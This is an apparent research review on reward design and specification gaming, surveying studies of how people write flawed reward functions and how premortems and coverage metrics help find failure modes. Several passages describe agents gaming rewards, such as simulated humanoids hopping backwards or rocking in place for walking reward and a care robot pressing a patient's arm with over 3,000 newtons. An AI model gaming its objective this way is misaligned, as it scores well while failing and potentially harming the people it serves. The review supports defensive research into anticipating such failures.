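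Published reward functions contain similar errors, so the one-hour time limit can't fully explain them. Knox describes a check on reward functions for self-driving cars that compares a drive that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. A car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 for crashing ends up with 3, while the parked car gets 0. Seven of the nine published reward functions that allowed this comparison gave the crash the higher total. The slides show four of the reward functions that the researchers reviewed, and all four penalise collisions. Their writers had evidently thought of crashes, which suggests that the mistake was in how the rewards and penalties added up.

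But understanding accumulation doesn't always prevent this failure. Participant P23 explained that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". P23 still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food was far away. By the arithmetic above, even a successful nine-step trip yielded slightly less reward per step than staying put. Neither explanation covers this case very well, because P23 understood the mechanism and knew the bad strategy, but apparently didn't check whether the final reward values prevented it.

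*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) also provides some evidence from people with no AI training, who specified behaviour either with rewards or by describing the end state they wanted. They did about equally well with both, although they much preferred describing the end state. This suggests that adding up rewards is not a barrier by itself. However, the researchers showed them the behaviour to aim for, and nothing in the tasks happened by chance. P25's problem depends on how often thirst occurs during a walk, which is harder to work out in one's head.

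The hungry-thirsty study can't show how much each explanation contributes. People who didn't mention accumulation may still have understood it, and ranking the states may have been a quick first draft that they meant to correct by testing. The percentages also don't show whether those who mentioned accumulation wrote better reward functions. A better test would be to describe a few strategies, including standing at the water, and ask participants which one would get the most total reward under their function. Those who answered incorrectly would have misunderstood what the agent maximises. Those who answered correctly but had submitted a bad reward function would have failed to think of the strategy in time.

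Participants in the study knew the true aim exactly and could have written it down as four numbers. Most real cases of specification gaming lack such a formula. For example, the people who rewarded ChatGPT's playful style didn't have one. A toy task with a known answer may therefore overstate the role of bad arithmetic relative to the failure to imagine how a reward could go wrong.

### Aids for reward writers

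Researchers have tested two aids meant to make reward functions easier to write. Neither requires people to list pathological solutions, but both are relevant to whether writers catch them.

#### One environment at a time

A reward usually has to work in many environments, and a change that fixes an agent's behaviour in one can spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment. A program then worked out which single reward would best explain them all. It assumed that each person's reward produced good behaviour in the environment they wrote it for, and drew no firm conclusion about anything else:

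chance of writing reward r in environment M ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that r produces in M)

Here β is the writer's assumed competence. The program multiplies these probabilities across environments to calculate how plausible each candidate for the true reward is, then plans with the average of the plausible ones.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on a grid world and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. The method took 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was also 70% smaller.

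These are large gains, but the participants were online workers, and the researchers had shown them the path the robot should take. The workers adjusted sliders until the robot followed that path, so the experiment measured how well they could reproduce a behaviour and did not test how well they could foresee a bad one.

The method also has limits that matter for the thirsty agent. In further experiments, it helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, and made little difference when every environment contained all five. Hunger and thirst arise in every layout of the grid, so P25 might have gained little. Someone also has to choose the environments, and a person who never considers food in the far corner won't write a reward for it. Some researchers have therefore built systems that propose test environments to the person writing the reward.

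#### Comparing the reward with a ranking

The second aid asks an expert to rank recorded behaviours from best to worst and then measures how far a reward agrees. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call the measure the trajectory alignment coefficient, a trajectory being a record of what an agent did over time. If there are no ties, it is:

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

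Their example is a car whose reward totals 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. These four options make six pairs. The reward function orders five of them as such a person would, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A score below 1 means that something is wrong, and the writer can locate the problem from the mismatched pair, here the gamble and staying parked.

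Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, using the hungry-thirsty task. Each participant received a ranking of 12 recorded episodes and chose between two ready-made rewards. With only the rewards and the ranking, participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the disagreements as well.

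The 65% is only a little better than chance, even though these people just had to tell which of two short formulas would work and didn't have to invent anything. One of them complained that it was hard to look at a reward and "guess what will happen". Much of the difficulty seems to lie in predicting an agent's behaviour, whether people misread the sum or fail to picture the strategy.

The measure would have caught P25's mistake if the records had included both drinking at the water and travelling for food. Over 200 steps, P25's reward totals about 60 for drinking and about −17 for travelling, but anyone who knew the task would rank travelling higher. If every recorded agent had travelled, the fault might not have shown. Muslimani and colleagues got varied records by partly training agents on different rewards, so specifiers only have to recognise which behaviours are better, not imagine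 them all. Bond and colleagues' students were much better at recognising their goals than at listing them.

The test was also favourable because the ranking came from the task's true measure, which a real expert would not have, and the time taken to make a ranking didn't count.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of choosing eight weights for a reward that trains a simulated spacecraft to land on a pad between two flags. All of them saw pairs of video clips, with the clip an expert preferred marked in each pair and the total their current reward gave each clip. Six participants also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five participants who didn't see it.

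That difference is large, but it comes from very few people. One perfect reward and four complete failures would produce the control group's average of 20% and standard error of 20 points, and one more success among those five would have doubled the average. Participants who had the coefficient also did nearly as much work, adjusting their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

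The researchers then had a program fit the weights to 148 of the expert's preferences. Agents trained on the fitted rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as the agents of participants who had the coefficient. Agents trained on the simulator's standard reward, which its designers wrote by hand, landed on the pad 100% of the time.

### When a language model writes the reward

In robotics research, language models now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods on simulated robots. In a typical run, a model reads a description of the task and writes code for eight reward functions. The system trains an agent on each, keeps the best reward, and gives the model the results. This cycle runs five times, so the system tries 40 rewards, compared with the four tried by a person working by hand for an hour.

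According to the paper, rewards from such methods typically far surpass human-written ones, but later rounds seem mostly to adjust the weights in a formula whose structure the model generated early on. Trying more rewards therefore doesn't necessarily mean trying more kinds of reward, and the pattern looks rather like design fixation.

More search also helps only if the measure used to pick the winner is sound. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained agents and rated whether the agent in each clip had done the task and whether it had done it naturally. On simple jobs for a robot arm, their ratings of success agreed well with the benchmark's scores (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation was only 0.36 on tasks for care robots and 0.26 on tasks for humanoids.

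Nine of the 67 humanoid agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards, the other made it rock in place, and both earned similar rewards. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching an itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

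There were only two raters, and both had a stake in the result because they helped write the paper. An ugly walk may also sometimes be good enough. But rocking in place is clearly not walking, and the benchmark's original reward function rewarded it, so the flaw existed before any language model started to search.

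## Measuring whether a list of failure modes has widened

A reviewer who lists 40 failure modes may have thought of only a few kinds of failure, just as a system that tries 40 reward functions may try only a few kinds of reward. Testing whether a premortem or a checklist helps therefore requires deciding what to count. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that AI red teaming, in which people look for ways to make a system fail, lacks consensus on its scope, structure and assessment. Engineering design and software testing have older measures, most of which can be applied to lists of failure modes.

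### Counts, categories and coverage

Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith (2003), in *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*, proposed four measures for a set of design ideas. Quantity is the number of ideas. Variety is the range of different kinds, which the researchers measure by sorting the ideas into a family tree. Two devices that use different physical principles count as much further apart than two that differ only in size. Novelty is how rare an idea is among all participants' ideas, and quality is how feasible it is and how well it meets the specification.

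They calculate novelty one feature at a time:

novelty = 10 × (T − C) / T

T is the number of ideas in the collection, and C is the number that share the feature. In a student contest to build a device that travelled as far as possible on compressed air, 34 of the 46 entries ran on the ground, so each scored 2.6 for that feature. The two that travelled on water each scored 9.6.

Instead of quality, raters can judge how plausible it is that the system would behave this way and how severe the harm would be. Dean, Hender and colleagues (2006), in *Identifying Quality, Novel, and Creative Ideas*, got high agreement between raters by giving each level of a scale a distinct description, but raters in a study of AI harms agreed much less. Raters may also be biased against strange ideas. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007), in *Idea evaluation*, describe a common tendency to underestimate the originality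 of novel ideas. If raters similarly judge failure modes implausible because they are strange, they will underrate the ones that specifiers are most likely to miss.

The last measure is coverage, the share of the failures that exist, or later occur, that the list contains.

An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. A robot vacuum cleaner earns a point for each gram of dust it collects, and a reviewer lists four ways this could go wrong. The robot might tip out its dust and collect it again, knock over a plant pot to get the soil, swallow earrings, or stay in the dustiest room and neglect the others. After an exercise meant to stimulate ideas, the reviewer adds knocking over the bin, knocking over an ashtray, swallowing coins and swallowing buttons. Nineteen other reviewers also make lists. Once in people's homes, the robot tips out its dust, scrapes fibres from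 the carpet, and jams the scale that weighs the dust.

| Measure | Before the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 4 | 8 |
| Distinct categories (making dirt, swallowing objects, neglecting rooms) | 3 | 3 |
| Reviewers who missed the rarest category on the list | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average plausibility, out of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Average severity, out of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Later failures that the list contains | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

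The exercise doubled the number of items and changed nothing else. A study that reported only the first row would call it a success.

The carpet is a borderline case because the list doesn't mention it but does include other ways of making dirt. A specifier who responded to the list by rewarding clean floors instead of collected dust would probably have prevented the damage, but one who added a penalty for each object on the list would not. So whether a broad category should count as covering a specific failure depends on how the specifier would use that category.

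Researchers often ignore near-duplicates like the coins and buttons when they count ideas. Sorensen, Ashworth and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity*, found no paper that corrected for them. They also object to averages, because adding an ordinary idea lowers a set's average novelty even though no idea has been removed. Shah and colleagues' variety score has a similar fault, since it divides by the number of ideas. The vacuum reviewer's score would fall after the exercise, and deleting the dull items would raise it again.

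Counting every failure equally can mislead too. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of hospital safety studies, describes a team that listed 102 risks by asking structured "what if" questions. The team's top 20 recommendations were judged to address about 75% of the total estimated risk. A shorter list could therefore have captured most of the risk, although the total included only the processes the team had considered.

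### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Calculating coverage normally requires the total number of failure modes, but biologists have a way to estimate totals they can't count. To find out how many deer live in a forest, they catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second group. If a third of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the herd. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, explain how the method works for software inspections, where each inspector's list is a catch and each defect is a deer:

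estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two inspectors find n₁ and n₂ defects, and m is the number that both find.

Suppose two reviewers list 12 and 10 failure modes, with 4 in common. They have found 18 between them, and the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30, so about 12 are missing. Now suppose both reviewers have just read about the same famous cases, and the overlap rises to 8. They have found only 14, and the estimated total falls to 15. Their combined list is shorter, yet it appears to be 93% complete instead of 60%.

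The formula assumes independence, meaning that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a failure mode whether or not the first did. Briand and colleagues point out that inspectors who collaborate will find more of the same defects, and that inspectors who specialise in different kinds of defect will find fewer of the same ones. Reviewers who share a fixation will also find more of the same failure modes, even if they never speak to each other.

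The formula also assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 30 failure modes, 10 obvious and 20 strange, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any obvious one and a 10% chance of finding any strange one. On average, each reviewer finds 8 obvious ones and 2 strange ones, and the two lists share 6.6 items, nearly all obvious. The estimate is then 10 × 10 / 6.6, or about 15, half the true number.

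Mistakes in matching the lists usually push the estimate the other way. If one reviewer writes "farms points" and the other writes "goes round in circles", someone has to decide whether both phrases describe the same failure. Missing one of the four matches in the first example would raise the estimate from 30 to 40. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that software inspections depend on this kind of human judgement. Briand and colleagues had two people merge the inspectors' lists to avoid double counting.

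#### How accurate the estimates are

Early users of the method couldn't check its estimates because they didn't know how many defects their documents contained. Briand and colleagues used eight requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects each, which professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected individually. The researchers combined the inspectors into every possible team of a given size and compared the method's estimate for each team with the true number of defects.

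The model behind the simple formula had a median error of −45% with two inspectors and −34% with three. With two inspectors, it would typically estimate 16 or 17 defects where there were 30. The researchers judged every method they tried too inaccurate for teams of fewer than four. For larger teams of experienced inspectors, they recommend a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations made the same recommendation, but that the field still needed experience of using such estimates in practice.

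Briand and colleagues tried to correct low estimates for small teams by multiplying them by a constant based on errors in other documents. This brought the median error close to zero, but the corrected estimates varied more, and for individual documents they were often still far too low or had become too high.

The method usually underestimates the total number of failure modes, so an estimate close to the number found is a poor reason to stop looking. If the estimate is well above the number found, reviewers have good reason to continue, as long as they weren't specialising and someone matched their lists carefully.

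Asking people how much they have missed may sometimes work better than Gettys's experiments suggest. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which software inspectors estimated how much they had found, with a median error of zero. Inspectors may learn to judge this because missed defects show up when the software runs. A specifier who has seen few of their objectives fail has had less chance to learn.

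### How many reviewers it takes

If one reviewer has a probability p of finding a particular failure mode, the chance of missing it is 1 − p. The chance that n independent reviewers all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted this curve to 11 studies of people testing or inspecting software interfaces. The average p was about 0.31, ranging from 0.12 to 0.58. At 0.31, five people have an 84% chance of finding a given problem. Failure modes that seldom come to mind are much harder to find this way.

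| Chance that one reviewer finds it | Chance that five reviewers find it | Reviewers needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 16 |
| 1% | 5% | 161 |
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 3,219 |

The bottom two rows use the earlier illustrative figures for the lagoon strategy, for specifiers who do and don't set aside their personal preferences. No laboratory will ask 3,219 people to review an objective, but it can change how its reviewers search. When p is small, a practice that makes each reviewer 20 times as likely to think of a given failure mode helps about as much as having 20 times as many reviewers. If everybody shares a blind spot that makes p zero, adding reviewers doesn't help.

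Using one average value of p also makes a review look more complete than it is. In the example with 10 obvious failure modes and 20 strange ones, the average p is one-third, and the curve predicts that five reviewers will find 87% of them. They would actually find about 61%, including almost all the obvious ones but only 8 of the 20 strange ones. Nielsen and Landauer's data may show the same effect. Fifteen people tested a set of office programs and found 145 problems, 76 of which turned up in only one person's test, so further users would probably have found more.

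### No complete list to check against

Nobody has a full list of the pathological solutions for a realistic objective. Such a list would have to include strategies that no person or system has yet found, and it could grow as systems become more capable. To measure coverage, researchers therefore need a substitute for the full list.

Historical cases are the easiest to get. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) applied two methods of predicting hazards to a clinic for patients taking anticoagulants, then compared the results with each other and with risks identified retrospectively. But records contain only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so if a team foresees a failure and prevents it, the record won't confirm the prediction. With AI objectives, reviewers may also recall known failures instead of predicting them.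 A reviewer who lists "circles to collect the same targets" may have read about the boat race.

A researcher who plants ten faults in an objective knows the exact number planted and can count how many the reviewers find. Briand and colleagues report an objection from software engineering that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The objection is even stronger for AI objectives, because researchers can plant only the flaws that someone has already imagined. They can partly avoid this problem by reusing real mistakes. Most of the defects in the NASA study were ones people had made while writing the documents or discovered later in development. A similar test for objectives could give reviewers P25's reward for the hungry-thirsty task and ask what an agent would do. Walia and Carver (2008) argue in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of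 naturally-occurring defects* that methods tested on known defects also need testing on naturally occurring ones before developers rely on them.

The closest substitute is a list made by training agents on the objective. Reviewers write down their predictions first, and researchers then compare them with the strategies the agents find. This can reveal strategies that no reviewer or researcher had in mind. But each run usually settles on one strategy, so a few runs give a short list, and Booth and colleagues' results suggest that a different learning algorithm might give a different list. Someone also has to recognise the behaviour as a failure, which took months in the case of the goblins.

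All three substitutes leave failures out, so a list that covers 80% of the known failures may cover far less of the full set. These gaps matter less when comparing two practices, because they affect both. The comparison becomes unfair if one practice is closely tied to the substitute. For example, a checklist compiled from past incidents will score very well against a record of those incidents, but may be no better than working without a checklist for identifying new failures.

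### What a fair comparison needs

*Damaged Merchandise* (Gray and Salzman, 1998) reviewed five influential experiments that compared ways of finding usability problems, and concluded that small faults in the experiments' design undermined much of what people thought they had learned from them. Some of the groups were so small that one unusually good evaluator could make any method look good. Such a person has much less influence in a group of 20 than in a group of three.

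An experiment on a practice for finding failure modes needs a reasonably large comparison group and should assign people to groups at random. Both groups should get the same total time, including any time spent learning the practice, because otherwise a longer list may only reflect a longer session. If one group gets a second attempt after a prompt, the comparison group should get a second attempt without one.

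The people who sort and rate the items should not know which group wrote them. Gray and Salzman criticise experimenters for classifying the problems found by one method with categories taken from another, which can favour the method that supplied the categories. For failure modes, the scorers could fix their categories and rules for merging duplicates before seeing any lists, then score all the lists in shuffled order.

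The results should include the number of items, the number of distinct categories, and how much of an outside set of failures the list covers. They should also include the number of items that turned out to be implausible or harmless, because a group can raise its coverage by writing down everything it can think of, and somebody then has to check it all.

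## Premortems

Gary Klein, the psychologist behind the earlier finding about chess players' first moves, developed the premortem with colleagues for project teams, who assume that their plan has already failed and explain why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes these steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
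3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and the group keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
5. The project manager later goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

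An ordinary review asks what might go wrong, while a premortem asks what did go wrong.

### New ideas or old doubts?

Advocates give two explanations of how this could help. The first is that assuming failure changes what comes to mind. A training sheet from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, *pre mortem*, reports Klein's view that even people who worry about a plan unconsciously restrict their thinking, because they assume it will work. If they start by assuming it failed, they can notice flaws they would otherwise ignore.

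The second explanation is that a premortem gives people permission to criticise. Naming a weakness doesn't look disloyal when the leader has asked people to do it. McKinsey Quarterly describes teams whose members competed to raise the most worrying issue and won admiration for their foresight.

Klein's best example fits the second explanation, because the team involved did not lack imagination. It was preparing to supply algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. One member, who had said nothing during a long kick-off meeting, pointed out in the premortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

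McDermott (2023) tells a similar story about a class on premortems that Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda, then asked for questions or comments. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but did not mention them. Nobody else spoke either, and the silence turned out to be part of the lesson.

Which explanation is right matters a good deal for AI objectives. Someone specifying an objective alone has no colleagues to fear, so a premortem can help only by bringing new strategies to mind. In a team, it might also help a junior engineer admit doubts about the reward function. But encouraging people to speak up won't reveal that an agent could circle in a lagoon if nobody on the team has thought of it.

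Collecting everyone's doubts anonymously before the premortem could help separate new ideas from doubts people already had but hadn't voiced. Items that appeared only afterwards would be more likely to be new, provided that a comparison group also got a second attempt at listing doubts.

### What the 30% figure measures

Klein's article cites one study, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They studied prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened. According to Klein, they found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

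Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, the study therefore does not show that people identified more reasons correctly.

The stronger claim has spread anyway. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, cites Klein's article for the claim that premortems increase the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. A medical paper, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, describes the result as a 30% improvement in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes.

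In the 1989 study, people gave more reasons mainly because they were told that the outcome was definite. Placing it in the past instead of the future made less difference, even though the term "prospective hindsight" suggests that the benefit comes from looking back. Asking "this project will fail; why?" might therefore work about as well as "this project has failed; why?", but "why might this project fail?" probably would not.

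Treating failure as certain could also lengthen a list of reasons without bringing new ones to mind. People may leave out a far-fetched reason when asked why a plan might fail, but include it when they have to explain a definite failure. This could still help specifiers, who sometimes think of a pathological solution but dismiss it as unlikely.

*A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) cites the 1989 study for the claim that people explaining an imagined failure tend to identify causal paths they miss when looking ahead. If so, a premortem would change the kinds of reasons people give as well as the number. A 30% increase in the number of reasons doesn't show this by itself, because the extra reasons could be variations on the others.

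Even if every extra reason were a new idea, a 30% gain would be modest. In the earlier example with 1,000 options, a specifier who considered 20 at random would consider 26 instead, and the chance of including the highest-scoring option would rise from 2% to 2.6%.

### Effects on confidence

Several direct tests of the premortem measured people's confidence in a plan, not how many kinds of failure they thought of. In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and a colleague asked 178 university students to evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, each under one of five conditions. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students had also come up with solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

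A smaller study from 2020, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott's *Premortem*, helps to show which part of the exercise lowers confidence. It gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach, under which everyone had five days to change their email password or lose access to the network. The premortem group imagined that the plan had failed completely, a second group imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (p = 0.024), and only the premortem group differed from the control group. The students who imagined success were also explaining a definite outcome, so certainty about the outcome was not enough on its own to lower confidence.

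In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in a group. They conclude that a small change in procedure led to better idea generation, but their results are ratings of confidence and understanding. They leave reasons and solutions to further studies.

A premortem could help indirectly by lowering people's confidence in their plan. In Bond and colleagues' experiments, students added far more goals to their lists after a warning that the lists were probably incomplete, and doubt about a plan might have a similar effect. But doubting that a plan will succeed is different from doubting that a list of its faults is complete. The experiments with the flu and password plans also don't show that the lower confidence was more accurate, because nobody knows how often either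 plan would have worked.

### Effects on the list itself

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff published the most relevant experiment in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to assess a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had a contact fuse.

A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique had produced it. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 on both. The scenario was based on a real project, so the panel could also check whether the teams had identified the severe and unexpected risks that people missed at the time. According to Collins, premortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks, proposed better changes to the plan, and were better at identifying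 the real project's risks. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem outperformed brainstorming in three of its hypothesis tests.

This is good evidence by the standards of the field. The participants were professionals, the scorers were blind to the technique, and the comparison with a real project measured a form of coverage. But with four to six people per team, there were only 17 to 25 teams, or perhaps ten for each technique. Some participants may also have known of the historical case and remembered it instead of predicting it. Random assignment should have spread those people across both techniques, but the premortem might still have helped them recall the case without helping anyone imagine something new.

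A bigger difficulty is that the premortem differs from brainstorming in more than the assumption of failure. In Klein's procedure, people write alone before anyone speaks, while brainstorming teams usually talk from the start. Groups that brainstorm together tend to produce fewer unique ideas than the same number of people working alone, so the private writing could account for some or all of the difference in results. Isolating the effect of assuming failure would require the brainstorming teams to write alone first too.

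#### Against another exercise about failure

Madeline Peabody's 2017 master's thesis at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with a closer alternative, an exercise that asks people to imagine the worst-case scenario. Both exercises focus on things going badly, so a difference between them can't be explained by only one group having thought about failure.

In one experiment, 72 people used one of the two methods to evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task. The number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the methods. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who did the premortem gave more reasons. Peabody sorted the reasons from both experiments into categories and found that their distribution differed between the two methods.

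Premortems and worst-case exercises may produce different categories of reasons without either method covering more categories. For example, premortems might produce many reasons about people, and worst-case exercises many about equipment. A combined list might be broader than either, which would be a reason to use both methods if time allows. The mixed result on quantity also suggests that the 30% gain over a question that treats the outcome as uncertain may shrink or disappear when the alternative is another good prompt.

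#### Cadets on a challenge course

*Premortem light* (2016) describes a field experiment in which 48 officer cadets tackled six unfamiliar challenges in small teams. Each team used a short premortem before half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans before the others. With the premortem, the teams made better plans and fewer errors, and fixated less while solving the problems, without taking longer overall. Peabody's thesis reports much the same result for 52 cadets, apparently from the same experiment.

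This study is the most direct evidence that a premortem can reduce fixation, and it measured what people did as well as what they wrote. But the cadets' task was rather different from a specifier's. A team on a challenge course can usually see when its approach is failing, while someone watching a reward curve may see only that the score is rising. The study also compared the premortem with the cadets' usual method, so a different exercise that made them stop and think might have worked just as well.

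### Premortems at work

EFCOG analysed 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. Each took about three hours and identified an average of 32 risks, for a total of 1,232. The projects then went through a second review based on lists of topics and the stages of the work. Of the 425 risks in the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortems and 112 from the second review.

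The method that goes first gets credit for every risk that both methods would have found, which weakens EFCOG's conclusion that premortems identify the vast majority of risks. Suppose there are 100 risks and each of two methods has a 65% chance of finding any given one. The first finds 65, and the second adds 65% of the remaining 35, or about 23. The first method then accounts for 65 of the 88 risks on the register, or 74%. The Savannah River figures are therefore what one would expect if the premortem were no better than the review that followed it.

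The 74% isn't a measure of coverage either, because it leaves out risks that both methods missed. The registers do show that a premortem is a quick way to start a list of risks, but also that a team can record about 30 risks in one and still miss many others.

In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (2022), Bettin, Steelman and colleagues described premortems on their own design for a tablet that libraries would lend to people with little computer experience. The tablet would connect borrowers by video to a human tutor. The six team members held one premortem on using the tablet and another on borrowing and returning it. Each time, they had only two minutes to write down possible failures privately.

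The team came up with 30 failures and 33 solutions in about an hour and a half. At the end they reviewed both lists for new ideas and identified 15 solutions that none of them had considered before. This review helps separate new ideas from old doubts, but it relies on people's memories of their earlier thoughts, and most of the procedure happened in front of colleagues. There was no comparison group, so an ordinary discussion of the same length might have produced as many new ideas.

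One item, about users losing enthusiasm, changed how the team thought about failure. The system might function, but people would still give up on it if it was slow or did not meet their expectations. This failure is much closer to specification gaming than a dead battery is, because every component does its job and the system still fails to serve its purpose. The team raised it without being asked for such cases, though it was only one of 30 items.

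Bettin and colleagues say that premortems don't guarantee completeness and suggest combining them with existing lists of risks in dangerous applications. Practitioners can sound more enthusiastic. Members of a red team that reviewed a couple of dozen US military concepts and strategies told the Atlantic Council that they always learned something new from a premortem. That is a fairly low bar, though, since many other exercises might also teach a team something new.

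### Blaming an imagined failure on bad luck

A premortem can also direct people's attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball results (937 people) or fantasy football results (708), set themselves health goals (615), or tried to solve anagrams (85). Some then imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others imagined that they had done well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing.

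The premortem reduced confidence, as in the earlier studies. But people who imagined failure were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than things within it, such as their skill or effort. Both effects were clearest in comparison with people who imagined success. Gandhi and colleagues also found no difference between the groups in how people tried to improve their results, such as by doing research or updating their prediction. This suggests that lower confidence does not automatically lead people to search harder.

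Some of the difference in blame may come from the people who imagined success. If they gave themselves too much credit, the premortem group would seem evasive by comparison, even if it wasn't unusually so. Luck also affects basketball results, so citing it isn't always an excuse.

Looking back may contribute to the effect. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* describes an experiment in which people attempted a scrambled-word task and then completed a sentence. Those who explained how things would have been better tended to mention factors they couldn't control, such as having too little time, while those who explained how the next attempt could be better were more likely to mention factors they could control, such as their strategy. Those looking back were considering a real attempt, though, and an imagined failure may not have the same effect.

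The bias matters for AI objectives because the fault is often in something the specifier wrote. A specifier who imagines that a project failed can blame poor training data, a weak learning algorithm, too little computing power or careless users. These are all plausible causes, but none of them prompts the specifier to re-examine the objective. In Klein's own examples, one answer attributed the imagined failure to the chief executive retiring and interest waning, and another blamed a government agency for revising its policies. Those may have been useful warnings to the company, but a similar list of reasons a reward function might fail could be long and varied and still include no pathological solutions.

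Teams may be less likely than individuals to miss their own mistakes when explaining a failure. If the person who wrote the reward blames the data, the person who collected the data has good reason to question the reward. Gandhi and colleagues studied people explaining their own results, so their findings don't show how much teammates would correct each other.

### A premortem for objectives

*Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommends that AI projects use premortems to foresee worst-case scenarios, and compares premortems to the wargames that US defence and intelligence agencies use. But a standard premortem may not be the best kind for finding pathological solutions, because most failed projects don't involve one.

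The robot vacuum cleaner earns a point for each gram of dust it collects. If its designers imagine that the product failed spectacularly, they may think of flat batteries, wheels that jam on rugs, or a cheaper rival. In each case the robot might collect little dust and score badly. Specification gaming combines a high score with a bad result, but the standard premortem prompt mentions only the bad result.

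A premortem for an AI objective could state that the system earned the top score and that the result was useless, then ask how this happened. None of the experiments described above tested this proposal. It keeps the part of prospective hindsight that seems to matter most, certainty about the outcome, and specifies which kind of failure people should explain. In the vacuum cleaner example, the question rules out flat batteries but still allows the answer that the machine tipped out the dust and collected it again.

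The prompt might also reduce the tendency to blame outside causes. If the system earned the top score, a weak learning algorithm or a short training run can't explain the failure, which leaves the difference between what the objective rewards and what the specifier wanted. People could still blame users or bad data, but they would have to explain how these led to a high score.

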